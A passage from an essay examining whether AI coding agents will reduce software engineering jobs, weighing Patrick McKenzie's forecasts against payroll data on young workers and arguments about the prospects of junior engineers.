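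However, the rewrite did not need many engineers. According to the Russian report, Sumner thought three developers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. That is some 780 days of work, about 71 times the 11 days he spent. The cost fell by much less, because the AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the total cost fell from $750,000 to about $176,000, a factor of 4.3.

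This makes McKenzie's condition harder to meet. In the earlier illustration, labour and price fell by the same proportion, so an elasticity above 1 was enough for employment to grow. With these figures, a 4.3-fold price cut would have to increase demand 71-fold to keep the same number of engineers employed, an elasticity of about 2.9. The real figure is lower, since the 11 days exclude the months of fixing that followed, and it will fall further if AI becomes cheaper. But whenever part of the saving goes to pay for computing, demand has to respond more strongly to price to keep engineers in work.

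### Slow institutions and unread code

McKenzie has another reason to doubt that AI will replace engineers quickly. In the 2025 conversation, he said that AI's abilities do not always set the pace of change, because existing institutions also have to accept it. Amazon and its competitors, for example, spent many years persuading companies to keep valuable data on computers in somebody else's building. He expected conservative companies to take a long time to let an AI change their software without a person checking the changes.

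The law sometimes requires a person to do work that a computer could do. For example, Americans who want to invest in a startup may need to prove that they are wealthy enough, which can involve adding two numbers and comparing the total with a third. Investors want a lawyer or an accountant to do this because the law recognises approval from those professionals. McKenzie has several times used a service that charges about $70 to have a lawyer look at the figures and click a button, and he guesses that the lawyer gets $25.

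The example is less reassuring for engineers than for lawyers. Most software does not need a licensed engineer's signature, and a legal requirement can preserve a job while reducing the work to a click. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case in a June 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quoted. They point out that software engineering has very few regulatory barriers, but argue that the evidence is nonetheless sufficient to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities pass some threshold.

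Slow adoption also does little to support McKenzie's prediction that demand for engineers will grow in the long run. A company that is slow to use agents will be slow to cut jobs, which protects engineers for a while, but it will also be slow to start the new projects that are supposed to create jobs.

In August 2025, McKenzie said that the industry would probably take 36 to 72 months to adopt the new tools, or until some time between 2028 and 2031. He thought there might then be vastly more code, and that after a further period of adjustment, engineers might review it only sporadically, perhaps picking pieces at random. AI might find and fix some bugs without anyone knowing. He suspected that 2024 was one of the last years in which almost all significant new code was seen by at least one person.

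Some programmers have moved faster than that. Nine months after McKenzie spoke, the Bun team merged a million lines of code that no person had fully read. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that, by August 2026, most proposed changes to Bun came from "Claude prompting Claude". Luu says the best software quality he has seen came from a process with extensive automated testing and no human review.

Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that nobody can take responsibility for software without understanding it. He accepts unread code only for prototypes, programs for personal use, and cyberattacks, where somebody else bears the risk. McKenzie's dates already look too late for the most enthusiastic teams, but they may still be about right for a bank.

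McKenzie's November 2026 essay raises a new problem for his project list. It describes Grimm, a tool at the hedge fund he advises that runs from two to a hundred or more copies of Claude at once. Recruiting a good developer takes weeks, he writes, while Grimm can add an agent in seconds. He allows that an engineer may still be more skilled or faster than a single agent, but he would not bet on that lasting. The red line on the list marks where a company runs out of engineers, and a company that can add agents in seconds can move that line without hiring anyone, until it runs out of people to manage the agents. Sumner managed as many as 64 agents at a time.

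## Employment records and his advice to people entering the field

In August 2025 McKenzie told Becker he was "particularly socially worried" that young people would hear that computers were taking over programming and choose some other field. He was nonetheless optimistic because of the history of compilers.

He also advises people to learn coding agents now, even if the first results disappoint. In June 2025 he argued that the effort would keep its value because the tools were improving so quickly that someone who gained nothing in June could try again in October and do better. Tzfati agreed, but added that agents would also become easier to learn, so it would never be too late to start. By January 2026 McKenzie was telling anyone who codes every day that spending a week with an agent was "by far the most important thing you can do" for their career that week.

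The advice is easy to follow, but it may not help a newcomer get hired, because if Tzfati is right, every other applicant can learn the tools too. And the January advice was meant for working programmers, who already know enough to judge what an agent produces.

McKenzie tells newcomers not to describe their own work as vibe coding. In June 2025 he compared the term to "blogging", a word that for years let people dismiss what were really essays. He caricatured an anxious young engineer who uses the term as announcing that he is the worst 19-year-old engineer in history. McKenzie had given the same warning about the word "programmer" in his 2011 essay. In *What you're actually getting paid in, with Leila Clark*, a 2026 episode, he told his guest to call her blog posts essays for the same reason, though he admitted that he sometimes forgets to do it himself.

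Tzfati replied that people use "vibe coding" for an activity, not as a job title. The name McKenzie prefers, "the modern practice of software engineering", suits his own work because he directs the agent with decades of experience. A more serious problem is that a beginner who cannot read the code would overstate his abilities by using that name, and an interviewer who is an engineer would probably notice.

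### What payroll records show

In the August 2025 conversation, Becker said his sense was that national data did not yet show AI reducing engineering jobs. That same month, three Stanford researchers published the first version of a study that looked at young workers separately. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends that study to June 2026.

The study used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The study ranked occupations by how far LLMs could take over their tasks, divided the ranking into fifths, and compared employment by age since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

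| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | down about 11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | up about 10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | up about 10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | up about 4% |
| Whole sample | up about 6% |

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their number had grown as fast as that of other young workers, so the shortfall is 19 percent. It was 15 percent in July 2025.

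The gap comes from hiring; companies have mostly not been dismissing these young workers. The share who leave or lose their jobs each year has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to help them do it. This is their most direct evidence that AI is involved, though they say they have not shown that AI caused the decline.

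The 19 percent is a figure for all exposed occupations, including customer service, and not for programmers alone.

### Other possible causes

Technology companies slowed their hiring in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic boom. A tax change in 2022 also stopped American companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. To test whether either explained the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, and then technology firms. The gap barely changed, so neither can explain the pattern across the economy.

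But the test excludes programmers, so it cannot show why their jobs declined. The hiring boom and the tax change may still account for a good part of the fall in junior engineering jobs, even if they had nothing to do with the fall in customer service jobs.

Interest rates also rose in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the adjustment relies on estimates that Zens and colleagues published in 2020, based on earlier rate changes that mostly affected goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may miss the effect of rates on office work.

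The best test of the offshoring explanation is to look at jobs that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers also lost ground in those of these jobs that are more exposed to AI, so offshoring is not the whole explanation. But programming can be done from almost anywhere, and a company that has learned to manage staff remotely may well hire them abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline.

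Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees weakens the result most. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points after the adjustment. The effects of education and AI exposure are hard to separate because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35 percent graduates. The adjustment may remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. It may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

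Part of the decline also predates ChatGPT. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations during the early pandemic, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

Official surveys show a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample and about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The latter result is also compatible with no gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that associates exposure to AI with higher employment across whole sectors up to 2024. It also cites a study by Tucker that finds less hiring of young workers in exposed industries, although part of that trend may predate ChatGPT.

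Entry into occupations exposed to AI has probably narrowed in the United States, and AI is a plausible reason for some of that. How much AI has reduced the hiring of junior programmers in particular remains uncertain, because the other causes affect them more than they affect most workers.

### Job postings and enrolment

Osmani's *Earning taste and judgment* cites research by the job site Indeed, which found that postings for junior and standard technology jobs had fallen 34 percent since early 2020, compared with 19 percent for senior staff and managers. The share of technology postings in which employers asked for at least five years' experience rose from 37 to 42 percent.

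Both parts of the market shrank, so these numbers don't support the idea that demand for engineers is already growing. They don't refute it either, because they count advertisements rather than jobs, and the comparison starts before the pandemic boom, which mixes AI's effect with everything else that has happened since. The "junior and standard" category also includes many people who are not beginners.

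Enrolment in US computing courses fell over the two years to autumn 2026, so students seem to have become more cautious. That fits McKenzie's fear about young people avoiding the field, though students who have watched recent graduates struggle to find work may be responding sensibly. The decline cannot explain the payroll figures, because the gap among young workers opened before enrolment began to fall. If the decline lasts, it will eventually reduce competition for the remaining entry-level jobs.

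### Growth with fewer newcomers

None of this contradicts McKenzie's forecast, which is about the total number of engineers. A profession can grow while fewer people enter it, if fewer people also leave. If 10 out of 100 engineers leave in a year and 11 newcomers arrive, the profession grows by one. If only five leave and seven newcomers arrive, it grows by two, even though there are over a third fewer openings for beginners.

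In the ADP sample, total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose 4 percent, while employment of young workers in them fell. This can't continue forever, because companies have to replace experienced workers who retire. But McKenzie's forecast is about the long run, and it could prove correct even if several years of graduates can't get into the field. To reassure them, he would have to show that companies will want beginners as well as experienced engineers.

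In the 2025 episode *Machine learning meets malware, with Caleb Fenton*, McKenzie said that tedious, detailed work has often served as an apprenticeship, including for junior programmers. He said software was becoming very good at finding the most important sentences in 2,000 pages of documents. He asked whether a law firm would still have a first-year lawyer do that at $250 an hour and, if not, how anyone would reach the higher levels of the profession, a question he called unsolved.

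His partial answer is that AI is an excellent tutor. He imagines a young engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning and doesn't want to wake a superior. An LLM can explain why restarting part of the system might make things worse, so the engineer avoids a mistake and learns something. This is a good way to train people, but the engineer in the example already has a job.

### Whether juniors lose or gain

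The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *What's going to happen to junior engineers?*, argues that juniors have the most to lose. He can tell at a glance whether an agent's solution is too complicated. He thinks he could not have done that as a junior, because he was then in the agent's position, working through tasks while senior colleagues occasionally corrected him. An agent now does that work for "pennies on the dollar". McKenzie also compares AI to a junior when he calls Claude "a very productive junior engineer", a discouraging comparison for people applying for junior jobs.

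Goedecke argues that managers have little reason to make sacrifices for the industry's future, despite the usual argument that companies must train juniors or run out of seniors. Few of the managers who decide on hiring expect to be in the same role in ten years. Juniors used to become worth their salary once they could handle small, well-defined tasks. If agents do those tasks, he estimates that juniors will need another six months to a year to reach that point, because they must first be able to supervise the agents.

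Goedecke also considers the argument that cheaper software will create enough work for everyone. For this to help juniors, he writes, AI would have to be powerful enough to produce a great deal of value but not to maintain its own software. Most of the new demand would still be for seniors, and juniors would benefit only if companies could not find enough seniors. He hopes for this outcome but does not expect it.

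Others think juniors have become a better investment. Willison (2025) quoted the programmer Kent Beck, who argues that an AI tool can cut the search for the right software component from three hours to twenty minutes, and that a well-managed junior spends the time saved on learning. Willison (2026) quoted findings from a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks that juniors are more profitable than ever, because AI shortens the period in which they cost more than they contribute. According to the findings, juniors also use AI tools better than seniors do because they have fewer old habits. Participants were more worried about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals.

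Goedecke doubts that growing up with AI gives juniors much of an advantage, since using it well depends more on designing software and reviewing code than on writing prompts. The retreat's rules conceal who said what, so outsiders can't check which companies found their juniors so profitable.

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Beck compares a junior who has AI to one who does not, and he is probably right that the junior with AI learns faster. Goedecke compares a junior to an agent that can do the same tasks today. A manager with a limited budget has to make Goedecke's comparison, and the decline in hiring is what we would expect if many managers have made it.

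In *What about juniors?* (March 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, suggests how junior engineers can adapt, and his advice resembles McKenzie's older advice. He writes that juniors have traditionally spent a long time learning the craft of programming, shielded from customers and business decisions. Now that machines are taking over much of the craft, he wants juniors to talk to customers and take charge of projects and deadlines much earlier, and to be on call when their systems fail. He thinks those willing to do this don't need to worry, while those who want to take well-defined tasks off a list have "a less clear path".

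This is sensible advice for a junior who has been hired, and McKenzie had been telling engineers to understand the business since 2011. But it requires more from employers, who have to trust a beginner with a customer and a deadline. Beginners used to earn that trust by doing well-defined tasks.

### Bargaining power

McKenzie's salary advice relies on a manager who badly wants to fill a job and an applicant who can go elsewhere. Any account of how AI changes that leverage is inference, but the effect probably depends on the applicant's experience. If agents multiply what a senior engineer can produce, the company loses more by leaving a senior post empty, and an extra $5,000 in salary matters even less. The manager has less need to fill a junior post if agents can do a beginner's tasks. He may also have many other applicants, which makes it easier to start again if negotiations fail.

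In the 2026 episode, Clark, a former software engineer at the trading firm Jane Street, said that an engineer whose manager dislikes them can find another manager fairly easily because good engineers are scarce. That may well be true of someone with four years at Jane Street, but it is much less true of a graduate who has sent dozens of applications and received no offers.

So far, pay data show little sign that newcomers have lost leverage once a company wants to hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure to AI and the starting pay of young workers. Among older workers, starting pay rose modestly faster in jobs more exposed to AI, which fits the inference about experience. For a time, young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. But if companies mainly stopped hiring lower-paid young developers, the average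 would rise without anyone being paid more. The figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

McKenzie's negotiating advice applies once a company has decided to hire someone, but the payroll records suggest that newcomers' difficulties come earlier. His most useful recent advice for that earlier stage comes from the episode with Clark, where he suggested working on things "you can keep" and show to people, even if that is only an essay published on a personal website.

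Agents make such work much easier for every applicant to produce, so an employer can probably learn less about an applicant from a finished program than in 2020. A program that strangers use or pay for is still hard to fake. A newcomer who can explain why people pay for it has also shown some of the business sense that McKenzie and Brooker both want engineers to have.
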